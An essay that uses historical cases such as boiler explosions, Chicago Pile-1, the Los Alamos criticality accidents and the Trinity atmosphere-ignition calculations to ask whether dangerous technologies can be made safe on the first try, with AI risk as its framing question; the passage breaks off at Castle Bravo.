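# Dangerous New Technologies That Had to Work the First Time: Historical Cases and What They Offer AI

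## What it means to have no room for trial and error

Most technologies become safe by trial and error. Some machines fail, engineers work out why, and the next design is better. A few technologies seem to rule this method out, because the first serious failure could do damage that nobody can repair. Their history is evidence about whether people can make a dangerous new technology safe without first learning from disasters.

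In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people will have to get highly capable AI right on the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt where failure would be bad enough to prevent another. If he is right, the precedents worth studying are older projects whose participants thought they also had only one chance.

### How trial and error made boilers and aircraft safer

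In April 1865 three of the four boilers on the steamship Sultana exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,500 people died. Nobody established the cause, and a country just out of a civil war had little interest in a full investigation. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts 159 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880 and more than 2,000 in the decade that followed. Boilers were also growing larger, and owners were running them at higher pressures, typically 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890.

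The turning point came in 1905, when a boiler in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof and killed 58 people. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, Massachusetts then set up a board to write boiler rules, and in 1915 ASME published a national code that most US states later put into law. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* notes that catastrophic explosions of pressure vessels are now extremely rare. For decades, though, designers and operators had little to learn from except their own and other people's accidents.

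Learning this way was slow and harmful. It was possible because each explosion did only local damage, so the rest of the country could investigate and build a better boiler.

Aviation also developed through trial and error, though its pioneers took more care to limit the harm from their mistakes. Otto Lilienthal made many successful glider flights before he lost control on one and broke his neck. The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind* describes how the Wright brothers tried to avoid his fate. They worked on control for years before adding a motor, sometimes flew their glider from the ground like a kite, and otherwise stayed low over soft sand. Even so, a later crash with Orville Wright at the controls killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. In 1929 commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, today's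 airlines would have more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year, according to a book review published by the LSE.

### Three conditions that people run together

When people say that something "has to work the first time", they may mean that failure cannot be undone, that the situation is new, or that no harmless test fully matches the real event. Each of these makes success harder for a different reason.

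**Failure cannot be undone.** Every death is irreversible, so this condition covers only failures that take away the chance to try again. Engineers then have to find every serious fault beforehand, including faults in the means of repair. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. NASA had foreseen trouble of that general kind and built the lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to manage the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut off the channel they needed to correct the mistake, and they never regained contact.

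Whether a failure is irreversible also depends on who bears the loss. Losing a probe is final for its team but not for the space agency, which can build another. Some failures become irreversible only because nobody notices them in time, so damage can build up before anyone knows there is an error to learn from. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) note that persuasive evidence of the harm done by the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate.

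**The situation is new.** Lessons from earlier projects may not apply, and no one can be sure beforehand which ones will. Worse, planners can draw the wrong lesson from experience. France built the Maginot Line of border forts based on its experience in the First World War, and left a gap at the Ardennes forest because its planners expected any attack there to move slowly. Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940 and defeated France.

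A new device may still work by familiar principles, though. A UCLA Law Review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds that societies manage risks better when they understand how the harm occurs, even if the technology is new. Yudkowsky agrees that this understanding helps but doubts that it is enough. His example is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 and lost three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers knew all the relevant physics. The most likely cause was a leaking valve that let fuel and oxidizer vapours collect in the feed lines and explode when the engine restarted.

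**No harmless test fully matches the real event.** The same probe shows how this differs from novelty. A centrifuge can imitate a launch and a vacuum chamber can imitate space, but neither reproduces eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. At the extreme, Manhattan Project physicists could not test whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, because a bad result would have left no survivors to observe it, as *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, by the research group AI Impacts, notes. *Rational Accidents*, by the sociologist John Downer, argues more generally that engineering tests and models have built-in limits, so even a rigorous assessment of a complex system can miss errors. Downer treats jetliners as the one technology that demonstrably reaches the reliability his argument says should be out of reach, but jetliners had decades of crashes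 to learn from.

An imperfect test is still worth running and taking seriously. Some French war games in the 1930s suggested that Germany might get through the Ardennes, but the army ignored them.

A project may meet only one or two of these conditions. The Wrights' gliders were new, but most falls were survivable and a glider flight was a fair test of control. The Mars Observer met all three conditions for its own team but only the last two for NASA as a whole. A project's room for error depends on which conditions it meets, and participants sometimes misjudged which ones those were.

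### Four explanations of a clean outcome

If a feared disaster never happens, the people in charge did not necessarily prevent it. Morone and Woodhouse began by asking why American civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe despite several close calls. They considered luck, harm that had not yet appeared, and one-off reactions that taught no general lessons, then argued that a fairly intelligent process deserved much of the credit. They also conceded that the ecosystem had so far been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected, which is a separate explanation. For the historical cases, four possibilities matter most.

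The first is good practice, meaning that people foresaw the danger and stopped it. Morone and Woodhouse say this usually involves protecting against the worst outcomes, erring on the side of caution, testing in advance, setting priorities and learning from mistakes. A historian who credits good practice should be able to point to a particular precaution and show that things would probably have gone worse without it. A long list of precautions is weak evidence if none of them was ever needed.

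Another possibility is that the natural margins were wide. The hazard was real, but the conditions people created were so far from those that would cause failure that even careless work might have succeeded. A wide margin and good practice can both contribute to a success. Engineers who measured the margin first and stayed inside it deserve credit for doing so, while those who discovered it only afterwards were lucky.

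Then there is luck. The system came near to failing, and something that nobody had arranged decided the matter.

Finally, the hazard may never have existed. The best-known candidate is recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, which biologists paused in the 1970s for fear of creating new diseases. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned Katja Grace to study the episode, and its summary of her report describes the specific dangers as "effectively nonexistent". If that is right, the precautions did not prevent an epidemic. They may still have been reasonable, since experts disagree over whether the biologists should have known better at the time.

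The distinction matters to anyone who hopes to copy a success. A later project can adopt good practice, but it cannot plan on luck, and it can rely on a margin only if natural conditions happen to provide one again. More than one explanation may hold in a single case, since a careful team can also be lucky.

### How little a clean record proves

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for records that contain no failures. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its chance of occurring in any one trial is at most about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues explained the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), at a time when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

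The derivation is short. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Suppose a factory tests 60 fuses of a new type and none fail. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/60, or 5%, on the failure rate. If the factory then sold 10,000 of these fuses, 500 could fail. At that failure rate, a test of 60 fuses would still show no failures about one time in 20. The rule is inaccurate for small numbers of tests, so the first rows below use the exact equation.

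| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per trial |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The top row applies to a first critical try, where a single success rules out almost no failure rate. Real records are often not much better. The surgical series that Eypasch and colleagues examined contained no fatal or limb-losing injury to a major blood vessel, yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

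The rule of three gives an upper bound, not a best estimate, and it ignores everything known before the trials began. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of an established contrast agent for medical scans that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent that has caused none in 167. The rule puts the bound for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. An analyst who starts by assuming that the two agents are probably similar gets a bound of 0.11%. An analyst who assumes no prior knowledge still has to choose among several statistical ways of expressing ignorance, and these disagree badly when the record is short. After ten trials without a failure, their bounds range from almost zero to 24%. With only one trial, confidence depends almost entirely on the quality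 of theory and other prior knowledge.

The rule also assumes that any failures would have been detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. The same questions apply when a laboratory reports no escapes.

Survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain to be seen, makes a clean record even weaker evidence of safety. If physicists on each of a thousand planets ran an experiment with a one in ten chance of destroying their planet, about 900 planets would survive. Historians on all of them would record a clean result, just as they would if the experiment had been harmless. When a disaster would leave no survivors, the fact that people are alive tells them very little about how large the risk was. Most feared disasters are smaller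 and would leave plenty of witnesses, so the bias comes instead from choosing which cases to count. Morone and Woodhouse could report a record free of catastrophe because they covered only the United States, which excluded the 1984 leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed several thousand people.

Near misses help to fill the gap, since they are usually more common than disasters and show how a disaster might have unfolded. Their lessons depend on why the sequence of events stopped. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, managers, maintenance crews, operators and designers had all made mistakes, but the average dose to people within fifty miles was less than 1% of the natural background radiation they receive in a year. The accident is evidence against the plant's operation but in favour of its last lines of defence. Luck seems to have played a larger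 part in a more recent case, when a panel known as a door plug blew out of a Boeing airliner in flight. Nobody died, but Downer observes in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the nearest seats happened to be empty and the seatbelt sign happened to be on. A record with no near misses is harder to interpret, because it may reflect a wide safety margin or poor reporting.

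### Six cases

Six efforts come close to fitting the opening question: the first nuclear reactor, the first atomic test (along with the particle colliders that later raised similar fears), the prevention of accidental nuclear explosions, the protection of planets from contamination, smallpox eradication, and recombinant DNA research. In all six, some people involved believed beforehand that one failure could be intolerable or irreversible. Early X-ray technicians, by contrast, did not know they were in danger, and many eventually lost their hands.

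The six cases are also well documented and differ in useful ways. Some depended on calculation and others on hardware, laboratory rules or work in the field, and they do not all meet the same three conditions. The atomic bomb is especially useful because, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) points out, all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build one, so historians can compare several versions of the same project.

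The six cases are not a random sample. All are famous, and most are famous for having turned out well. Even if all six had been free of failures, independent and drawn at random, the table above would still allow a failure rate of 39%. The cases can show that success is possible and how people achieved it, but not how often to expect it.

These efforts were "without prior failures" only in a limited sense. The people in charge had smaller or related failures to learn from, but not the one they feared most. The builders of the first reactor knew about radiation injuries because other people had already suffered them. Smallpox had killed people for centuries before anyone set out to eradicate it, and doctors had long experience with the vaccine. Nuclear weapons were involved in serious accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion.

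## The first nuclear reactor, built in a city in 1942

On 2 December 1942 the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started the first nuclear reactor, in a squash court under the stands of a disused football stadium at the University of Chicago. Chicago Pile-1 was a stack of about 385 tons of graphite and 46 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, held up by a wooden frame. The team wanted to show that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, planned to use larger reactors to make plutonium. Nobody had sustained such a reaction before, and if the team lost control of this one, the accident would happen in the middle of a large city.

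### Why Compton allowed the site

Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, had planned to build the pile in the Argonne Forest, well outside the city. The project's supervising committee, S-1, had judged that site safer, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago, IL*. But in late October the construction workers there went on strike, and the buildings would clearly not be ready before the end of the year. UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* reports that Fermi then told Compton he could run the experiment safely on campus.

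Compton agreed because he trusted Fermi's calculations and feared delay. The Americans believed they were racing Germany to the bomb. The army was also negotiating with the chemical company DuPont over a $350 million plutonium plant that depended on principles the pile had yet to demonstrate.

Compton did not consult the people who would bear the risk. He later said that he had told neither the university's president nor the mayor, according to The Caucus Blog (2021). He also did not tell General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, or the S-1 committee. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes "a brief scare" when the committee found out in November, but the work went on. A few physicists who badly wanted to do the experiment had in effect accepted a risk on behalf of Chicago. They turned out to have good technical reasons for their confidence, but nobody outside the project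 could check those reasons.

### The multiplication factor

The course of a chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor, *k*, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, sustains itself at a steady rate if *k* is exactly 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. The steady state is called criticality, a term unrelated to Yudkowsky's "first critical try". Neutrons that escape through the surface cause no fissions, and a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons this way, so *k* rises as builders add material.

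Builders can tell how close they are to criticality before they reach it. Uranium gives off a few neutrons of its own accord, and in a pile below criticality each of them starts a short chain. One neutron leads on average to *k* more, then *k*², and so on, which gives a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.9 the pile multiplies its stray neutrons by 10, and at *k* = 0.99 by 100. The count grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, so its reciprocal falls towards zero. Builders can plot the reciprocal as they build and predict where it will reach zero.

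### Approaching criticality in measured steps

To compare materials, the team first built about thirty smaller piles that could not go critical, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) reports that, in a pile too large to lose any neutrons, *k* would be 1.032 for uranium oxide in ordinary graphite, 1.039 for oxide in purer graphite and about 1.07 for uranium metal. These values left little margin for neutron leakage, so the crews put the best material near the centre.

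They then built the full pile one layer at a time. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the middle, where neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured its activity. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this count, which corrected the reciprocal for the pile's changing size and shape. Some of his readings were:

| Layers built | Foil activity (counts per minute) | Corrected reciprocal |
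|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two rows reaches zero at about layer 56, which is where Fermi put the critical point. Lines through earlier pairs of rows reach zero at about layers 52 and 54, so the method erred on the safe side by predicting the critical point too early. Well before layer 56, the builders inserted strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and removed them only once a day to take a reading. They stopped building at layer 57.

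This precaution mattered because the original design called for about 75 layers, based on early estimates of the critical size that were too high. Fermi later concluded that the small piles had led the team to underestimate *k* by 0.003 or 0.004. A crew that trusted the design and took no readings would have passed the critical point with nearly twenty layers still to lay.

The team used the same approach on the day. With the other rods out, the physicist George Weil pulled the last control rod from the pile in steps of about six inches or a foot. After each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as it should when *k* is still below 1. Fermi calculated in advance where the recording pen would stop, and he ordered the next step only after it had stopped there. If a prediction had failed, the team would have learned, before the reaction could sustain itself, that it misunderstood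 the pile. In mid-afternoon Fermi told Compton that the next step would make the reaction self-sustaining and that the pen would keep climbing. It did, and the pile ran for 28 minutes, reaching about half a watt.

### Delayed neutrons

The pile was controllable because a small share of its neutrons arrived late. Most neutrons are "prompt", emerging at the instant of fission, but about 0.65% come from the fragments of the split atom, on average about 13 seconds later. Physicists at the Carnegie Institution of Washington discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939, more than three years before the experiment.

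Their effect is easy to estimate. When *k* is slightly above 1, the power doubles in a time of about

0.69 × *T* / (*k* − 1)

where *T* is the average time between one fission and the next that it causes. With every rod out, Chicago Pile-1 had a *k* of about 1.0006. A prompt neutron in a graphite pile takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause another fission. With prompt neutrons alone, the power would therefore have doubled about every 1.2 seconds, or some 50 times in a minute. Delayed neutrons are rare, but they are so slow that they raise the average *T* to about 0.08 seconds. That gives a doubling time of about a minute and a half. The estimate is rough, and Fermi measured a doubling time of about one minute.

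This protection ends if *k* exceeds 1 by more than about 0.0065, a threshold physicists call prompt criticality. Beyond it, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones, and the power shoots up. Because the team stopped one layer past the critical point, the pile could get less than a tenth of the way to this threshold even with all its rods removed, so no mistake with the rods could have caused a fast runaway.

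The team relied on delayed neutrons, which Fermi credited with making the pile "rather easy" to hold at a constant level. One of the pile's control rods took 20 seconds to go in, which would have been far too slow if the power had been doubling every second. But the control system's engineers wrote that they had also prepared rather elaborate controls because they knew so little about how the first pile would behave.

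A slow runaway could still have killed people. If the power had kept doubling every minute, it would have risen from half a watt to about 500 watts in ten minutes and 500 kilowatts in twenty, unless heat had slowed the reaction. Ten days after the first run, the team ran the pile at 200 watts and measured the radiation around it. Scaled up to 500 kilowatts, those readings amount to a lethal dose within minutes for anyone standing beside the pile. But the danger would have grown slowly enough for people to respond. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, when someone asked Fermi what he would do if anything went wrong, he answered, "I will walk away – leisurely".

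### The shutdown devices

Any one of the cadmium strips could stop the reaction, and the team had several independent ways to put an absorber into the pile. Electromagnetic catches held the automatic safety rods outside. If the neutron count passed a set limit or the current failed, the catches released and weights pulled the rods in within about two seconds. Any of three detectors could trigger this. Another weighted rod, named Zip, hung from a rope tied to the balcony rail, and the physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut it. Three more men waited on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution if the rods jammed. Every group had rehearsed its part.

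Shortly before lunch, a safety rod slammed into the reactor because someone had set its limit too low. The false alarm was an unplanned test of the automatic safety device, and the device worked. Accounts differ on how the later, successful run ended. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Fermi ordered the Zip rod back in, but according to Fermi's own report, the automatic device stopped the run.

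Hilberry later recalled that he "felt silly as hell" holding the axe, according to Argonne National Laboratory. He was there in case the calculations were wrong. The arrangements were weaker in one respect, since the pile had no radiation shield and more than forty people watched from the same room.

Good practice and a wide natural margin both contributed to the result, and luck seems to have played little part. Delayed neutrons provided the margin. The team knew about them, took measurements as it approached the critical point, and then stayed far inside the limit.

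### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, also had to find out when an assembly would go critical. They worked with plutonium and enriched uranium, and often raised *k* by surrounding the metal with a reflector, which sends escaping neutrons back. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) describes how two of these experiments led to deaths.

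On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian was building a wall of tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. A brick slipped from his hand onto the assembly and took it past prompt criticality. He pushed the brick away and took the stack apart, but he had received 510 rem and died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was giving a demonstration with the same plutonium core. A screwdriver held up one edge of the upper half of a beryllium shell, and the shell slipped and closed. Slotin pulled it off at once, but he had received more than 1,000 rem and died nine days later.

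Slotin knew how to do such work more safely. He is listed among those present in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and he co-wrote the appendix on the pile's control equipment.

The laboratory had also received warnings. In February 1945 a uranium assembly designed to produce brief bursts produced one about 60,000 times larger than usual, which blistered the material. In June water leaked into a box of enriched uranium and set off a chain reaction that exposed people to a non-lethal dose. Hutchinson and colleagues note that nobody classed either event as a criticality accident at the time. Experimenters were using the uranium from the June accident again three days later.

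*Thirty Years at Pajarito Canyon Site* (Paxton, 1978), a history by a former leader of the group, recounts that after Daghlian's death physicists continued to handle urgently needed assemblies by hand until Slotin's accident. The laboratory then banned hand operation, and in 1947 it opened a facility where the operators sat a quarter of a mile from the experiment.

### Why the same community succeeded in Chicago and failed at Los Alamos

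Hutchinson and colleagues caution against calling the experimenters careless, because thousands of troops were dying every day and nobody could yet accurately calculate how such complicated assemblies would behave. These points are fair, but they do not explain the contrast with Fermi's team, which had also worked under wartime pressure and with less knowledge. Daghlian's accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's came nine months after that.

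At Los Alamos, adding one brick around a plutonium core could use up the margin that delayed neutrons provided. No single slip could have done that in Chicago, where the last full layer of bricks raised *k* by less than 0.001. The Los Alamos assemblies also had no graphite to slow the neutrons, so each generation took only about a hundred-millionth of a second. Both men reacted quickly, but the burst was over before they could move.

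The design of the fatal experiments made this worse, because a falling piece of reflector would increase the reaction, whereas a falling weighted rod in Chicago would stop it. Los Alamos already had a better arrangement for some of its uranium assemblies but did not apply it everywhere. In those assemblies, a machine raised the lower half from below, and the system shut down automatically if the neutron count rose too high.

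Attitudes probably mattered too. The Chicago experiment was a single event, and everyone involved could picture what failure would mean for the city. At Los Alamos, where staff were in effect learning by trial and error, similar experiments had become routine, and an accident threatened only the people in the room.

Its new rules called for neutron monitoring, predictions from readings taken below criticality, two independent safety devices, written procedures and, for nearly all experiments, remote operation. Fermi's team had followed the first three in 1942. The main change was remote operation, which did not stop mistakes. Lady Godiva, a bare uranium assembly that produced about 1,000 deliberate bursts, twice exceeded its safe limit, and the second time it was damaged beyond further use. Paxton counts six other occasions when an assembly went prompt critical by accident. Yet his group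 worked for 25 years without a disabling injury. With nobody standing next to the experiment, the physicists could again survive their errors and learn from them.

### Later reactor accidents

The success in Chicago did not make later reactors safe. Chicago Pile-1 produced half a watt on its first run and needed no cooling, whereas power and plutonium reactors ran at many millions of watts for years and built up large stocks of radioactive material. In 1957 a reactor at Windscale in England caught fire while its operators were heating the graphite to release energy that years of neutron bombardment had stored there. Fermi's pile was too weak to have revealed this problem. At SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, withdrawing the central control rod alone could take the reactor past prompt criticality. In 1961 an operator lifted that rod too far by hand, and the explosion killed all three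 men present. At Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, operators had switched off safety systems for a test and brought the reactor into a state where boiling in the cooling water increased *k*. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods pushed water aside as they entered, which sped up the reaction for the first few seconds.

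## The first atomic test and the particle colliders: ruling out catastrophe by calculation

Fermi's team could approach the critical point in steps and stop at any of them, but the physicists who exploded the first atomic bomb, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, could not. Some of them had once feared that the bomb's heat might start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. They had to rule this out by calculation before the test, code-named Trinity. More than fifty years later, physicists faced a similar task with particle colliders, where they understood less of the relevant physics.

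### Teller's question in 1942

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists in Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. One idea was to use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released more energy. The physicist Edward Teller asked whether the bomb might also set off fusion in the air. Hans Bethe, who was there and later headed the theory division at Los Alamos, recalled Teller's question in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He said Teller had in mind a reaction in which two nitrogen nuclei collide, turn into carbon and oxygen, and give off a lot of energy.

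Oppenheimer took seriously the idea that an atomic bomb could ignite the air. He took a train to Michigan to consult his superior, Arthur Compton, at Compton's holiday home (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). The two men concluded that they would need further experiments to confirm that the air could not ignite, but nobody did those experiments before Trinity.

Bethe had meanwhile worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and he remembered Teller and Oppenheimer quickly accepting this. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that ignition had seemed possible only because Teller had made very cautious assumptions. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, a theorist at Los Alamos. Time's *The Work of Many Men* credits Konopinski with proving that even a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the atmosphere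 or the ocean.

Few people outside the project knew of the question, the public learned nothing of it during the war, and no outsider checked the answer. Bethe believed that even Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's. AI Impacts quotes one scientist who complained that the question had got into a document sent to Washington, after which officials kept asking about it. At the test site, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a senior government science administrator, briefly thought it had, because the flash was much longer and brighter than he expected.

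German leaders had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave him no final answer on whether a fission reaction could spread without limit. Ord points out that if Teller's fear had been correct, a secret German test could have caused the same disaster as an American one.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, though popular accounts often treat it as the calculation that cleared the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but it remains unpublished, so the evidence for what physicists knew before the test comes mostly from their recollections.

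Those recollections differ. Bethe said in 1991 that he had been completely certain. In October 1945, however, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists at Trinity were extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to stress its relative safety. Still, he wrote the letter three months after the test, while Bethe gave his interview 46 years after it.

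### The energy balance in LA-602

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated both rates over a wide range of temperatures and compared them.

On the gain side they concentrated on nitrogen. It makes up most of the air, and its nuclei yield more energy than oxygen when they fuse. Each nitrogen nucleus gains energy at an average rate of

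½ × *N* × ⟨*σv*⟩ × 17.7 MeV per second

where *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air and *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other. The cross-section, *σ*, is the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the nuclei, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two of them. An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit suited to single nuclei. Physicists also use it for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees.

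Nobody had measured the cross-section, so the three men chose values that exaggerated the danger. They set it at 2 barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, which is roughly the size of the colliding nuclei and amounts to assuming that every collision causes fusion. In the more pessimistic of two versions, they kept this value even at low energies, where the electric repulsion between nuclei prevents most fusion. They also assumed that every reaction released 17.7 MeV, the yield of the most energetic outcome they considered likely, in which the nitrogen turns into magnesium and an alpha particle (a fast helium nucleus). At first, they also assumed that all this energy stayed where it was produced.

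Energy is lost mainly through radiation. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays whenever a nucleus deflects them (bremsstrahlung). Cool air is so transparent to these X-rays that the energy escapes. The electrons therefore stay cooler than the nuclei, at the temperature where they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. The authors solved for that temperature and then calculated the rate of loss.

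The three physicists called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. It is in the thousands at low temperatures, falls as the air gets hotter, and reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV. At that point each nitrogen nucleus gains about 1.3 million MeV per second from fusion and loses about 2.1 million to radiation. The reaction would still die out, but they called the small margin the one disquieting feature of their result.

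### The volume of air and the remaining doubts

Two further arguments did not depend on that narrow margin. The first concerned how much air a bomb would have to heat. Alpha particles from the reaction would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a ball of hot air with a smaller radius would lose energy too quickly to keep burning. At 10 MeV, the nuclei in a ball of that radius would hold as much energy as 23,000 megatons of TNT, more than a million times the yield of the Trinity bomb. The paper estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, which made the bomb about 100 million times too weak. It also estimated that a powerful enough bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

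They also considered fusion that produces carbon and oxygen, the reaction Bethe remembered from 1942. These heavier nuclei stop sooner, so a ball about 7 metres in radius might be enough. But the reaction releases less energy, so the safety factor is higher.

The second argument was that a larger fire would lose energy faster. In a big enough ball of hot air, X-rays would hit fast electrons on the way out and take energy from them, an effect known as inverse Compton scattering. According to the calculation, this extra loss would put out the reaction within a few hundred metres.

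They ended by cautioning that the atmosphere might burn in some less simple way than they had modelled, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might produce enough shock and radioactive contamination to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They considered further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Wiescher and Langanke date the report's declassification to 1979, so few people could read it for three decades.

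### Later checks on the calculation

Five months before LA-602, Bethe (1946) made a different case publicly in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, when the US Navy was planning nuclear tests at sea. He noted that a bomb's casing and other inert parts absorb much of its heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Stars contain all the elements that are common in air and water, yet even at stellar temperatures, hydrogen takes several million years to use up the carbon in the sun. Bethe estimated that this is at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion.

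The comparison with stars used nature as a test. If nitrogen or oxygen reacted easily at these temperatures, stars would have used it up. Bethe conceded that astronomers' figures for the inside of a star were themselves theoretical, so he offered the comparison only as supporting evidence. He also insisted that any improved bomb would need its own detailed check before it was tested.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee made the missing measurements, using an accelerator it had built to study collisions between nitrogen nuclei and between oxygen nuclei. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody directly told the young physicists who did the work why the data were wanted. The physicists found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

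In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, examined what conditions would allow a nuclear detonation to spread through a planet's air or oceans. They concluded that no circumstances could start one on Earth. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as Earth's could sustain one, but only if an explosion of 20 million megatons set it off. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, had a yield of about 50 megatons.

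The danger Teller raised never existed, so Trinity would have been just as safe if nobody had checked. The physicists still deserve credit for checking, since they could not have known this in advance. Their weakest decision was to go ahead without the measurements Compton and Oppenheimer had thought necessary. In their defence, they did not need an exact cross-section for an argument that assumed every collision causes fusion.

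### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an account of a conversation with Compton, the key passage of which is reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Compton reportedly said he would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly lower. He also told Buck that accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity.

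In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the Bulletin. Bethe answered that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that nobody had ever calculated such a probability, because ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts notes that Compton, who had died in 1962, never disputed Buck's article, but that is weak evidence that the article was accurate.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure of three in a million. LA-602 supports his doubt, since it compares two flows of energy and contains no probabilities. Compton may have named three in a million as the highest risk he would tolerate, and Buck or Compton may later have mistaken that limit for a calculated result. If Compton did use it as a limit, it was a high one.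 With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it equals about 7,000 expected deaths, before counting anyone born later.

### How Castle Bravo exceeded its predicted yield

Bomb designers' calculations could be badly wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos expected a yield of 5 megatons, but the bomb produced about 15.

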